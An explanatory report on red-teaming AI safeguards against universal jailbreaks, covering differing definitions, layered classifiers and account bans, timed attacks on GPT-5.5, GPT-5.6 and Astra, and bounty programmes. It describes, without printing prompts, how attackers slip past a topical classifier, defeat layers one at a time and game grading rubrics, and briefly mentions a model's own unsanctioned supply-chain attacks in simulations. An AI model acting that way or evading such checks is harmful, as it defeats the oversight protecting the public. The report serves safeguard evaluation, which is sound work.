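# Red-teaming AI safeguards against universal jailbreaks: methods, time budgets and what a pre-release test can show

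## What a universal jailbreak is and what testers are attacking

Red-teaming an AI model's safeguards means attacking them, usually at the developer's invitation, to learn how they fail before a hostile user does. A safeguard is any measure intended to stop a model from giving harmful help. It may be a refusal learned in training, a separate program that screens the conversation, a ban on an account, or a limit on who can use the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test them before releasing a model and publish some of the results in a system card, the report that accompanies the model and covers its capabilities, risks and safeguards.

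Much of this testing now concerns cyberattacks. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. By September it had put another, GPT-6 Astra, in its top category, "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), with the right tools and access, that model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anyone who gets past the safeguards of such a model can use these abilities in an attack.

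A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to give help its safeguards exist to block. In a proposal for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic notes that their severity varies widely, from those that unlock one minor misbehaviour to those that unlock a wide range of harmful outputs. A universal jailbreak is at the severe end of that range because one method works across many forbidden requests without a redesign for each. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that draws on two years of testing with most of the leading developers, Xander Davies contrasts the one-off case of a model saying something toxic with a universal jailbreak, which keeps producing accurate and harmful information over the many exchanges that a harmful project needs.

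### How much a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal

Everyone agrees on the rough idea. The thresholds differ, and enough to change a test's result.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines universal jailbreaks as those that succeed "across many different prohibited requests", without specifying how many. OpenAI required attacks from its outside contractors to produce forbidden output on multiple examples, which it judged by separate rubrics for cybersecurity and biology. After this first screen, OpenAI tried the attacks on longer hacking benchmarks, because its chief concern was whether a jailbroken model could complete a long task.

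Anthropic's researchers set a much more demanding standard for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) require a method that reliably works on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out highly detailed, specific answers. They assume a would-be attacker with no training, who cannot check whether an answer is right, needs help at nearly every step, and gains little from general knowledge. So they gave their testers ten target questions and compared the answers with those of an unguarded model. On the looser of two criteria, a jailbreak had to answer all ten with at least half the unguarded model's detail. The stricter one required a similar level of detail.

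FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models from several developers, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk domain. It wanted one rule for all developers. FAR.AI complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that developers had until then described their safeguards in their own terms, mostly by comparison with their own previous model.

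Suppose an attack gets answers to eight requests out of ten, each with a third of the detail an unguarded model would give. It could count as universal under FAR.AI's rule, because eight in ten is more than three quarters and the rule does not measure how useful an answer would be to a criminal. It would fail both of Anthropic's criteria. It would probably pass OpenAI's first screen, and the result would then depend on how well the model could still hack. A claim that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition they used.

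Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a common rubric that scores a jailbreak on capability gain, breadth of that gain, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. Universality roughly corresponds to breadth. A very broad jailbreak that degrades the model's output too much for it to produce working code would score high on breadth but low on capability gain.

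### One request through the safeguards of GPT-5.6

Testers looking for universal jailbreaks usually attack a whole system, of which the model is one part. GPT-5.6, a family of three models (Sol, Terra and Luna, from largest to smallest) that OpenAI released in July 2026, is a good example because OpenAI describes the system's layers in some detail. For instance, a user with an ordinary account would violate OpenAI's policy by asking the model, working as an agent with tools, to search another company's live servers for flaws and chain them into a break-in.

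The first obstacle is the model itself, which OpenAI trained to refuse requests of this kind, including those that use known jailbreaks. This training presumably stops most careless attempts.

On Sol and Terra, an activation classifier runs while the model answers, so it can catch harmful content when an attacker's wording has got past the model's refusal. Classifiers flag or block harmful content. Some are separate models, but this one reads the main model's internal activity. If that activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms harm, the system ends the answer. Otherwise the text resumes, and a user with a harmless request sees a short pause.

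A second route covers every conversation on all three models. A fast topical classifier checks only whether messages concern cybersecurity or dangerous biology and chemistry at all. Our attacker's request obviously does, so the system passes it to the safety reasoner, a slower model that OpenAI trained to reason about flagged text. The reasoner classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk class. The fast classifier has to identify the subject correctly but doesn't have to judge harm, so an attacker who can make a hacking task look like something else to it may avoid the reasoner entirely.

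Account enforcement works on a longer timescale. When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may review it automatically or manually, and may then add monitoring, tighten the blocking, cut off the riskiest capabilities or ban the user. Repeated attempts to chain exploits count towards the account's risk level even if each message looks tolerable on its own. With Astra, OpenAI also made the model itself refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk.

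Trusted access lets legitimate users get past some of these blocks. Security professionals who verify their identity can join OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme and get help that the system would deny to our attacker, such as validating a vulnerability in an authorised environment. Monitoring continues, and the highest-risk help stays off limits. OpenAI also requires individual members to turn on stronger account security, presumably because an attacker who hijacked a member's account could bypass several layers at once. OpenAI restricted access further for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its plan to offer reduced cyber refusals at launch only to a smaller, separately approved group.

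Sharma and colleagues compare such an arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an attack succeeds only where the holes line up. Adding layers helps only to the extent that they fail on different inputs, and two classifiers that learned from similar examples may well miss the same attacks. OpenAI tries to avoid this in biology by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers.

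It also matters which layers of the safeguards a test attacked. The jailbreak evaluation in the robustness chapter of the GPT-5.6 card targets the model without the classifiers that surround it in the product, so its scores describe only that layer. The developer can keep all the layers in place only while it hosts the model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, points out that once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone can remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors. OpenAI has kept the same design for its newer hosted models, giving GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same set of safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

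### Why cyber is hard to guard

To fix a flaw in a program, a defender often has to find it and show that it is exploitable, which is also what an attacker has to do. The two may make the same request, word for word. The text that a classifier can read mostly doesn't show who owns the system or what will happen next.

Some domains have clearer boundaries between permitted and forbidden requests, at least in part. Sharma and colleagues' rules for chemical weapons could permit high-school chemistry and forbid the purification of restricted chemicals. The boundary is less clear in biology, where troubleshooting a virus experiment can be legitimate work. In cybersecurity, the core work of the profession overlaps with what attackers do. OpenAI's policy therefore lets ordinary users ask for help with debugging, security education and human-led searches for vulnerabilities, and restricts work according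 to its scale, autonomy and target. An answer about a single software flaw is often not evidence of a jailbreak, because OpenAI would have allowed it anyway.

A developer also cannot simply tighten every safeguard, because false alarms affect harmless users, quite often people defending systems against attack. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and admits that this gets in the way of harmless users, who can retry on a less capable model. Before Astra's launch, it again warned of more friction than it ultimately wanted.

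The other peculiarity of cyber misuse is its length, which helps the defence. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with an attack takes "dozens to hundreds of iterated turns", where a turn is one step in the exchange between the model and its user or tools. It argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's effort rises exponentially, so jailbreaks for a single task matter comparatively little.

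The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *p* be the chance that the safeguards block any one turn, let the turns be independent, and let a block end the run. The chance of finishing *n* turns is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% chance of a block and 100 turns, that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An attacker would need some 170 attempts on average to complete one. The 5% is only an illustration (OpenAI reports that its monitors caught 80.6% of a deliberately difficult set of cyber cases), and the result is sensitive to it:

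| Chance of a block per turn | Runs that finish 25 turns | Runs that finish 100 turns | Runs that finish 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 37% | 13% |
| 5% | 28% | 0.6% | 0.0035% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.003% | less than one in a billion |

So a leaky safeguard can still be a good one, provided the task is long. But the calculation leans on both of its assumptions.

The first is that a block ends the run. If the attacker can reword the blocked turn and carry on, 100 turns take about 105 attempts, and the number of attempts grows in proportion to the length of the task, not exponentially. Account enforcement can make the attack difficult again. Those 100 turns produce about five blocks on average, so a system that reviews or bans an account after three would usually catch the attacker before the end. The classifiers and the account rules therefore depend on each other more than a list of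 layers suggests.

The second assumption is that the outcome of each turn is independent of the others, which does not hold for a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak exploits the same weakness at every turn, so if it works on the first it will very likely work on the fiftieth. Suppose a jailbreak fails completely in one run out of twenty and works at every turn in the other nineteen. The chance of a block on any given turn is still 5%, but 95% of runs now finish, compared with 0.6% if turns were independent. Two systems with the same block rate per turn can therefore differ more than a hundredfold in how often they let an attack through, and an average over single prompts will not reveal the difference.

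Real jailbreaks fall somewhere between these extremes. They can also make the model worse at its task, so testers look at capability retention, the share of the model's normal skill that remains when someone uses it through a jailbreak. OpenAI checked this on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, by turning the blocking off and comparing the model's success rate with and without the jailbreak. It measured the attack's success separately, by counting how many of the tasks an attacker could solve while getting past all the safeguards across hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it aims to make finding one take "considerable time and effort". This is why so many results in this field are given in hours, attempts or dollars.

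### Safeguard tests and capability tests

A safeguard test is run with a model's protections on to see whether anyone can defeat them. Capability tests measure what the model can do, so evaluators turn the protections off or reduce them, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. In an evaluation of the open-weight model Kimi K3, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explains that it and UK AISI disabled the system-level safeguards of the closed American models in the comparison to reduce refusals and measure maximal capability. The public versions of those models have the safeguards enabled.

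News coverage blurs the difference between capability tests and safeguard tests. In December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the safeguards and that no human defenders were watching the network. The runs therefore tested capability, and the result was alarming. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes AISI's reminder that safeguards and monitoring stand between such a result and a real attack, then adds that those barriers "may not meaningfully stop an attack". That may be true, but Zero Energy is no evidence for it, since the runs had no safeguards to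 get past.

The time an unprotected model takes to break into a network is easy to confuse with the time human experts take to break a model's protections. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports the first kind of time. Its headline uses the fastest run, and the article mentions the missing guardrails much further down. Some months earlier, The Decoder had reported the second kind, the six hours UK AISI needed to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* is short but keeps the two apart. It describes the simulated attacks, says that these do not necessarily reflect what the public can use, and then turns to the jailbreak.

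An estimate of risk needs to account for both the model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards. If a model is weak, broken safeguards are mostly an embarrassment for its developer. A highly capable model with working safeguards is dangerous chiefly if those safeguards later fail.

### Who tests, and how much they can see

The developer's own staff test first and for longest, using both automated and manual attacks. Contractors come next. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI engaged four private red-teaming organisations, which worked for more than a month from 3 June 2026. Adam Gleave, chief executive of FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that his organisation also does pre-release testing for many developers. Government institutes, mainly UK AISI and CAISI, test under voluntary agreements. Members of the public can join through bounty programmes, which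 pay for jailbreaks, though Gleave finds that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting them.

What each group is attacking depends on how much of the system it can see. An ordinary attacker gets a refusal or a cut-off answer and has to guess which layer caused it. Testers with grey-box access can see part of how the system works. OpenAI let its GPT-5.6 contractors read the safety reasoner's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before a verdict) and see the classifiers' labels in real time. UK AISI had the same access plus the exact wording of the policy, and found universal jailbreaks in every round of its cyber testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for UK AISI in earlier tests of biological safeguards.

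Seeing each layer's verdict can greatly shorten the search. Suppose an attack must pass four layers, and a random variation of it has a one in ten chance at each. A tester who sees only the final outcome needs about 10,000 tries, while one who sees each verdict can solve the layers one at a time, at about ten tries each, and finish in about 40. This is the best case for the tester, because a change that gets past one layer is often blocked by another. Still, a few hours of grey-box work may correspond to a far longer search from outside.

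The time recorded for a jailbreak also omits what the testers learned beforehand. OpenAI prefers red-teamers who have worked on several of its launches, because they know its policies and bring techniques that succeeded before. When such a team breaks a new model in an afternoon, it is drawing on years of practice.

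## Timed attacks by government and contracted experts

In May 2025, a team from UK AISI began trying to defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The team continued through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and the August launch of GPT-5. OpenAI described the work in September, and later tests of cyber safeguards followed much the same routine. UK AISI and OpenAI were mainly trying to find and fix weaknesses rather than measure how long a criminal would need, which is much of the reason the published hours are hard to interpret.

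### How an engagement runs

The developer and the testers first agree on access. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. The testers could read the monitor models' chain of thought, so when an attack failed they could see what had led to its detection. OpenAI also provided "helpful-only" variants of its models, which lack certain guardrails. Testers can use these variants to learn what a complete answer looks like, or to work on the monitors without first getting past the model's refusals. OpenAI also turned off account bans and disabled some mitigations so that UK AISI could probe one component at a time.

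The testers then need forbidden queries, meaning requests that the system ought to block. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that the company supplied these queries for the model's cyber test in April 2026. For biological tests of the same model, it supplied some of the prompts and marking schemes, while experts developed other marking schemes. A developer knows its own policy best, but it will tend to choose requests it has already thought about, and its classifiers have probably learned from similar ones. If the testers break through on every query despite this bias, the result is stronger evidence that the safeguards are weak. A failure to break through is harder to interpret, because different queries might have given a different result.

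UK AISI's team of biosecurity specialists and specialists in attacking AI systems searched for jailbreaks both by hand and with automated techniques. Someone has to judge the answers an attack gets, since a model can comply with a request and still answer badly. AISI looks for attacks that extract forbidden information roughly as accurate as what a similarly capable model would give without safeguards.

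UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met roughly once a week. Depending on the report, OpenAI made engineering changes to the product, corrected how the system enforced a policy, or trained its classifiers further. It also used a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found against the monitors to measure whether the monitors were improving. The testers also discovered configuration errors that let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Better classifiers would not have caught this content, because it never reached them. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the testers attacked them again.

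UK AISI judged that the full system became substantially stronger during the work. Towards the end, finding a universal attack on it took sophisticated techniques, and the attempts set off many moderation flags. If account bans had been switched on, the flags would probably have got an attacker banned before the attack was ready. OpenAI does not say how many hours UK AISI spent, but it reports more than 5,000 hours of other biological safeguard testing across three campaigns.

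The same account also covers CAISI's attack on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which tested whether an outsider could take over an innocent user's session. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities, which its team at first thought useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. On further analysis, the team combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the whole chain worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI was not testing biological safeguards or trying to get forbidden help out of the model, so the result has no direct bearing on jailbreaks. It does show that a tester's verdict can change with more analysis, since CAISI would have reported two harmless bugs if it had stopped a little earlier.

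### Ten minutes and seven hours in biology

The best evidence that developers can make jailbreaking harder for experts comes from AISI's trends report. Testers got answers to biological misuse requests from two unnamed leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The earlier system took ten minutes of expert time and the later one more than seven hours, roughly a 40-fold increase.

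The two times measure rather different activities. On the earlier system, the expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, while on the later one, the testers had to invent a new universal jailbreak. The factor between the two times therefore depends heavily on that one public vulnerability. If the developer had patched it the day before the test, the expert would have had to find something else. This might have taken one hour, making the increase sevenfold, or five hours, making it only 40%.

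The change in the kind of work matters more than the factor. Anyone who came across the right web page could have broken the earlier system. The later one apparently withstood publicly known attacks, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

AISI's explanation of the improvement also gives no reason to extrapolate to 280 hours for a system released another six months later. AISI attributes the improvement to additional layers, such as better refusal training and real-time monitoring, and to more work by companies on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. It has seen no strong evidence that greater capability alone makes models more resistant to attack. More capable models may even be easier to attack if a weaker monitor can't follow everything they can. Further progress of this sort depends on companies choosing to keep spending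 on safeguards.

To succeed, the testers needed an attack that made the model comply with a high proportion of requests it had learned to refuse. AISI cautions that compliance doesn't establish that the information was accurate or that a novice could have used it.

None of this applies to cybersecurity. On the same model, AISI's experts needed much more time to jailbreak biological requests than other kinds. AISI suggests two reasons. Developers often build a monitor for a single category of misuse, which leaves the others exposed, and a category with few legitimate uses is easier to restrict without affecting legitimate customers. Cybersecurity has many legitimate uses, so the second reason implies that it should be among the hardest categories to defend.

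Even within biology, two recent models from different providers required very different amounts of expert time to jailbreak for the same category of request. Some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. AISI also found malicious requests that a model answered without any jailbreak, so the hours needed to develop a universal jailbreak are irrelevant to those requests.

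### Six hours on GPT-5.5

When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, it found a universal jailbreak that drew forbidden content from the model on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. The attack took six hours of expert red-teaming to develop, according to OpenAI, which is the most specific figure for cyber safeguards. The jailbreak also worked in multi-turn agentic settings, where the model uses tools over a series of steps.

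The agentic result is the most worrying because a jailbreak that keeps working across turns removes much of the protection that comes from the length of a real cyber operation. Getting forbidden content over ten steps is much easier than steering a model through two hundred. OpenAI doesn't say how long the agentic tasks were or whether the model finished them, so it is unclear how much of that protection the jailbreak removed here.

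After UK AISI's government testers broke an earlier version, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. By the time OpenAI published the card, the testers had not been able to verify the final configuration meant for the public, because the version they received had a configuration fault.

Contracted testers did get results on the final configuration. OpenAI had them work from high-priority misuse prompts chosen to test the boundary of its cyber policy, and some of their attempts targeted the safety reasoner. Their campaigns helped confirm that later configurations resisted attack strategies that had worked on earlier ones. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from these campaigns. UK AISI found its jailbreak in a separate test, and OpenAI doesn't state in the card whether the launch version blocked that one too. It may well have, since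 OpenAI knew of the attack while making the updates. But a patch should at least block a known attack, and UK AISI's retest would also have tried to get round the patch.

In 2025, UK AISI found configuration faults among the vulnerabilities in the product itself. These faults matter because if OpenAI could send a misconfigured version to a government tester in the weeks before a launch, it could presumably release one too.

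The safeguards performed better in the biological campaigns on GPT-5.5. Persistent experts could get the model itself to fail, but the safety reasoner identified the high-priority jailbreaks, and the launch configuration blocked those that OpenAI had verified. CAISI also tested GPT-5.5 before release, in biology and cybersecurity. Its cyber specialists worked mainly with the launch version and switched to a version with reduced refusals whenever it refused. The cyber testing was therefore a capability test and did not measure how hard the refusals would have been to overcome.

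### Round after round on GPT-5.6

UK AISI and OpenAI completed several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 in 2026. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, and OpenAI acknowledges that they often took only hours to develop. The GPT-5.5 test had left open whether a universal jailbreak could keep working throughout a long agentic task. On GPT-5.6, some did, including during vulnerability discovery and exploit development.

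The jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's skill intact on public benchmarks of offensive cybersecurity. The model could retain somewhat more of its skill on these benchmarks than on targets it has never encountered, because it may have seen the problems during training and may still recall their solutions when a jailbreak has muddled its reasoning. Recall probably doesn't explain the whole result, but concern about training exposure led OpenAI to build a new set of exploit problems when it assessed Astra.

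How search time changes between rounds is more informative than any single find. If a system has a hundred independent weaknesses, each enough to support a universal jailbreak, and the developer removes two per round, 94 remain after three rounds and the next search will take hardly any longer than the last. If the system began with seven, only one remains, and the next search will take noticeably longer. Testers saw this slowdown in the biological work of 2025. The cybersecurity results look a lot more like those of the system with a hundred weaknesses, because UK AISI kept finding jailbreaks and expected further red-teaming to turn up similar ones even after OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate those it knew about.

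This inference would be stronger if OpenAI had reported how long each round took, because "often within hours" could cover a rise from two hours to twenty. OpenAI's patches may also have been good, with UK AISI's testers improving as fast as the safeguards because they could read the monitor's reasoning throughout. In that case, the safeguards would have become harder for an outside attacker to break with each round, even though the testers' results stayed the same.

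The four private organisations contracted to test the safeguards worked over the same period, with access from 3 June, 36 days before OpenAI published the system card on 9 July. They attacked through a custom connection that behaved like the product, and they combined human experts with automated methods. OpenAI fixed problems as the reports came in and states that it had mitigated all the contractors' findings before launch. It doesn't say how many findings there were, how many people took part or how long they worked. The dates are a very loose guide to effort, because the period may include days when testers were waiting for a patch or writing up, and four organisations could have put in anything from a few hundred hours to several thousand.

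### A null result on Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private contractors conducted dedicated jailbreak testing on the company's next flagship model and found no jailbreak that met the criteria. Some of this apparently large improvement in under two months is probably real, because OpenAI had put considerable effort into training Astra to resist jailbreaks, but the test had also changed.

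In the GPT-5.6 campaign, an attack passed the initial screen if it produced forbidden output on multiple examples. For Astra, the assessors first asked how much forbidden behaviour an attack unlocked, and then how much it degraded the model. In cybersecurity, they screened attacks on part of ExploitBench, a benchmark that requires a model to develop working exploits from known vulnerabilities. Writing an exploit is much harder than writing a forbidden paragraph, so an attack that would have counted as a promising lead for GPT-5.6 in June might not have passed the screen for Astra in August.

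OpenAI's own searches, conducted with privileged access to the model's chain of thought and the internal policies, did find new jailbreaks that elicited help with exploit development. OpenAI says it added mitigations for them. So jailbreaks could still be found before launch, at least by people with more access than the contractors had and perhaps under a looser standard of success.

The contractors may also have seen less than before. For GPT-5.6, they could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought. For Astra, OpenAI describes feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards but doesn't mention the chain of thought. The card also doesn't give the hours the contractors spent, so a reader can't tell whether the result is closer to "no jailbreak in 50 hours" or "no jailbreak in 2,000 hours", which would be very different findings.

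No government result fills the gap. The card's account of jailbreak red-teaming covers OpenAI's automated work, the four private organisations and the nonprofit SecureBio, but no safeguard test by UK AISI or CAISI. UK AISI published a finding about Astra on 28 September, but it concerned the model's own unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, not whether a hostile user could get past the safeguards.

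SecureBio tested biological safeguards without a timed attack, by giving the guarded system a fixed set of requests, called BioTIER, and counting refusals. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The other 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse got an answer of some kind without any jailbreak. This is less alarming than it sounds, because SecureBio's standard for refusal need not match OpenAI's policy, and SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that answers which escape refusal vary in risk. Still, the time experts take to find a jailbreak is relevant only to requests that the system blocks in the first place.

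SecureBio went on to test GPT-6.2 Astra, on a schedule that suggests how little time testers have before a launch. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The whole engagement lasted less than three weeks, and SecureBio had the updated versions for only one week of it.

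SecureBio found a serious gap when it tested the model with its system-level biological classifiers switched off. An early version rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under similar conditions before its own release. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task. The versions with full production safeguards had refused all along, so a test of the complete product would have recorded a perfect score and missed the weakness in the model's own refusals. Grey-box access is most valuable for findings like this one. An outside attacker could have exploited the weakness only if the classifiers also failed, which is when a developer wants the model itself to refuse.

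### What the clock measures

The seven hours in biology and the six hours in cybersecurity are less comparable than they look because the test conditions differed, so the published times may not show a real trend.

| Published effort | Domain | Inside access, as published | What the attack had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, unnamed system, 2024–2025 | Biology | Not stated | Get a high rate of compliance with forbidden requests |
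| Over 7 hours, unnamed system released six months later | Biology | Not stated | Get a high rate of compliance with forbidden requests |
| 6 hours, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | Not stated for the safeguard test | Draw forbidden content on every query OpenAI supplied |
| "Often within hours", GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Cyber | Monitor's reasoning, exact policy wording, live classifier labels | Work across many cyber requests, in some cases through long agentic tasks |

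These times also reflect unusually experienced attackers. By the time of its trends report, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years and had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Few criminals are likely to have had comparable practice, so a time of six hours for this team does not predict how long a typical attacker would take.

The six-hour figure leaves out what the team had already learned from earlier work. UK AISI had been reading the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors since May 2025, eleven months before the GPT-5.5 test, although for biology rather than cyber. GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards were the latest version of a design that OpenAI had been developing over its three previous releases. If the testers had spent, say, 200 hours on earlier OpenAI systems, the jailbreak could be said to have taken either six hours or 206. Six is the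 better number for predicting how the same team would do on the next model. Something nearer 206 may be more realistic for a capable group that has never attacked OpenAI's systems before.

Experience can lose its value if a developer changes the design enough. A newer model can also be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models were less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and that OpenAI adjusted their refusal limits. The time needed to jailbreak one model is therefore not a reliable minimum for its successor.

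Even for testers with the same skill and knowledge, "six hours" is ambiguous. OpenAI's sentence is about how long *this attack* took to develop, so it might leave out time the testers spent on ideas they abandoned. The clock may have started when they received the model, or when they hit on the approach that eventually worked. Six hours might be one person's working day or three people's morning, and automated attacks may have been running in the background. Estimating the effort an attack takes requires person-hours, including those spent on failures, while designing an alarm requires elapsed time, because that determines how long the defenders have to notice.

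Despite these caveats, the six-hour result shows that a jailbreak existed and that a team with that knowledge and access developed it in at most six hours against that version of the safeguards. The figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the time anyone less well equipped would need. As a single timed success, it is also weak evidence of how long the next search would take.

### Less access, more people

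Developers reasonably object to headlines about six-hour jailbreaks because real attackers don't have grey-box access and risk losing their accounts. OpenAI argues that because UK AISI faced neither limit in the 2025 tests, it could find certain failures that malicious users would be much less likely to encounter. This seems right for testers and attackers of the same skill.

Outside attackers have more time than a red team, and there are more of them. UK AISI's engagement on a model may last weeks, while the model may stay on sale for months. A red team has perhaps a dozen members. A widely available model will attract many more attackers, and only one has to succeed if the method then spreads.

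The balance between these considerations depends on how many outside hours equal one hour of expert work with inside access. If the ratio is 100 to 1, six expert hours equal 600 outside hours, which fifteen people could put in during a 40-hour week. At 1,000 to 1, they equal 6,000 hours, or ten weeks for the same fifteen people. An organised criminal group or a hostile state could put in either amount. A lone amateur would need fifteen weeks of full-time work to reach even 600 hours, with no guarantee of a result.

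The multiplication overestimates the attackers in one respect, because it treats their hours as interchangeable. Fifteen strangers who don't share notes will spend much of their time repeating one another's failures. Bans also interrupt the search. An outsider who loses an account after every few attempts has to keep starting again with less information, whereas an expert team gets steadily better at understanding a system.

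In another respect, the comparison is too favorable to developers, because outsiders can build on published work. The ten-minute jailbreak in AISI's trends report used a vulnerability that was already public, so an outsider would presumably have needed about as much time as a tester with inside access. Inside access helps a great deal in finding a new attack but hardly at all in looking up a published one. Outsiders also have no reason to report what they find. UK AISI reported its jailbreaks directly to the people who could fix them, but a criminal's jailbreak keeps working until somebody notices.

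The developers' strongest argument rests on account bans, and the evidence for it comes from biological tests, where attacks set off large numbers of flags during development. OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 cyber tests doesn't give the number of flags that UK AISI's jailbreaks set off during development. Bans may be less effective in cybersecurity because legitimate defenders set off the same classifiers all the time. A developer that banned accounts after a handful of flags would lose many of the customers it most wants to help, so it has to tolerate more flags before banning an account, which also helps attackers.

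Developers could largely work out how expert hours convert to a criminal's hours by giving two equally skilled teams the same system and comparing how long each takes to jailbreak it. One team would use the ordinary product with bans enabled, while the other would see the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI's accounts of the tests on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such comparison. Until a developer publishes one, any conversion is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

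## Bounties and large groups of outside testers

Software companies have long paid bounties to outsiders who report security holes, and AI developers have adapted the idea to safeguards. The developers admit up to a few hundred people, give everyone the same short list of forbidden questions, and pay the most for a single method that gets the model to answer all of them. They hope someone will try something that a small team of experts didn't think of.

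### Marking the answers

A model can comply with a forbidden request and still leave out everything that matters, so Sharma and colleagues used a rubric to mark the answers attackers obtained in Anthropic's 2024 programme. They put every forbidden question to an unguarded, "helpful-only" model and built the rubric from the key points of its answers. Another model then counted how many of those points appeared in an attacker's answer. To pass a question, the attacker needed at least half the helpful-only model's average score. For example, if the rubric had twelve points and the helpful-only model averaged ten, an attacker needed five.

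The rubric gives credit for mentioning the right things, which doesn't always make an answer useful. In most of the best-scoring reports from the 2024 programme, attackers reworded the question until it looked harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to contain many of the points. Sharma and colleagues read such answers and found that many would have helped a criminal much less than their scores implied. They concluded that the attackers had targeted the marking, which was the weakest part of the system.

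Errors of this kind favored the attackers, so they make a failure to find a universal jailbreak more convincing. Sharma and colleagues admit that the grader could also err in the other direction, because it had trouble telling common knowledge from actionable information. A rubric that a model writes from its own answers will also contain that model's mistakes.

Jailbreaks can damage a model's reasoning as well as shorten its answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Counting the topics an answer covers may miss some of this damage.

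### The 2024 programme

In August 2024, Anthropic invited applications to attack an unreleased safeguard, offering up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Anthropic mentioned both cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in the invitation, but all ten questions in the programme that followed were about CBRN. The safeguard consisted of two classifiers, one checking the user's messages and the other checking the model's answer as it appeared. Anthropic called them Constitutional Classifiers because it trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

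Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, nearly all from a pool of 800 applicants. A Claude model scored the applications for effort, skill and ethics. The programme ran through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outside researchers for reports of flaws. Participants knew how the safeguard was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit a report once after learning which of their answers had passed. Only 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times.

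Participants submitted 113 reports, of which 85 were relevant and not superseded. No report answered all ten questions with half the unguarded model's detail, although nine answered more than six. When answers had to be similar in detail to the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

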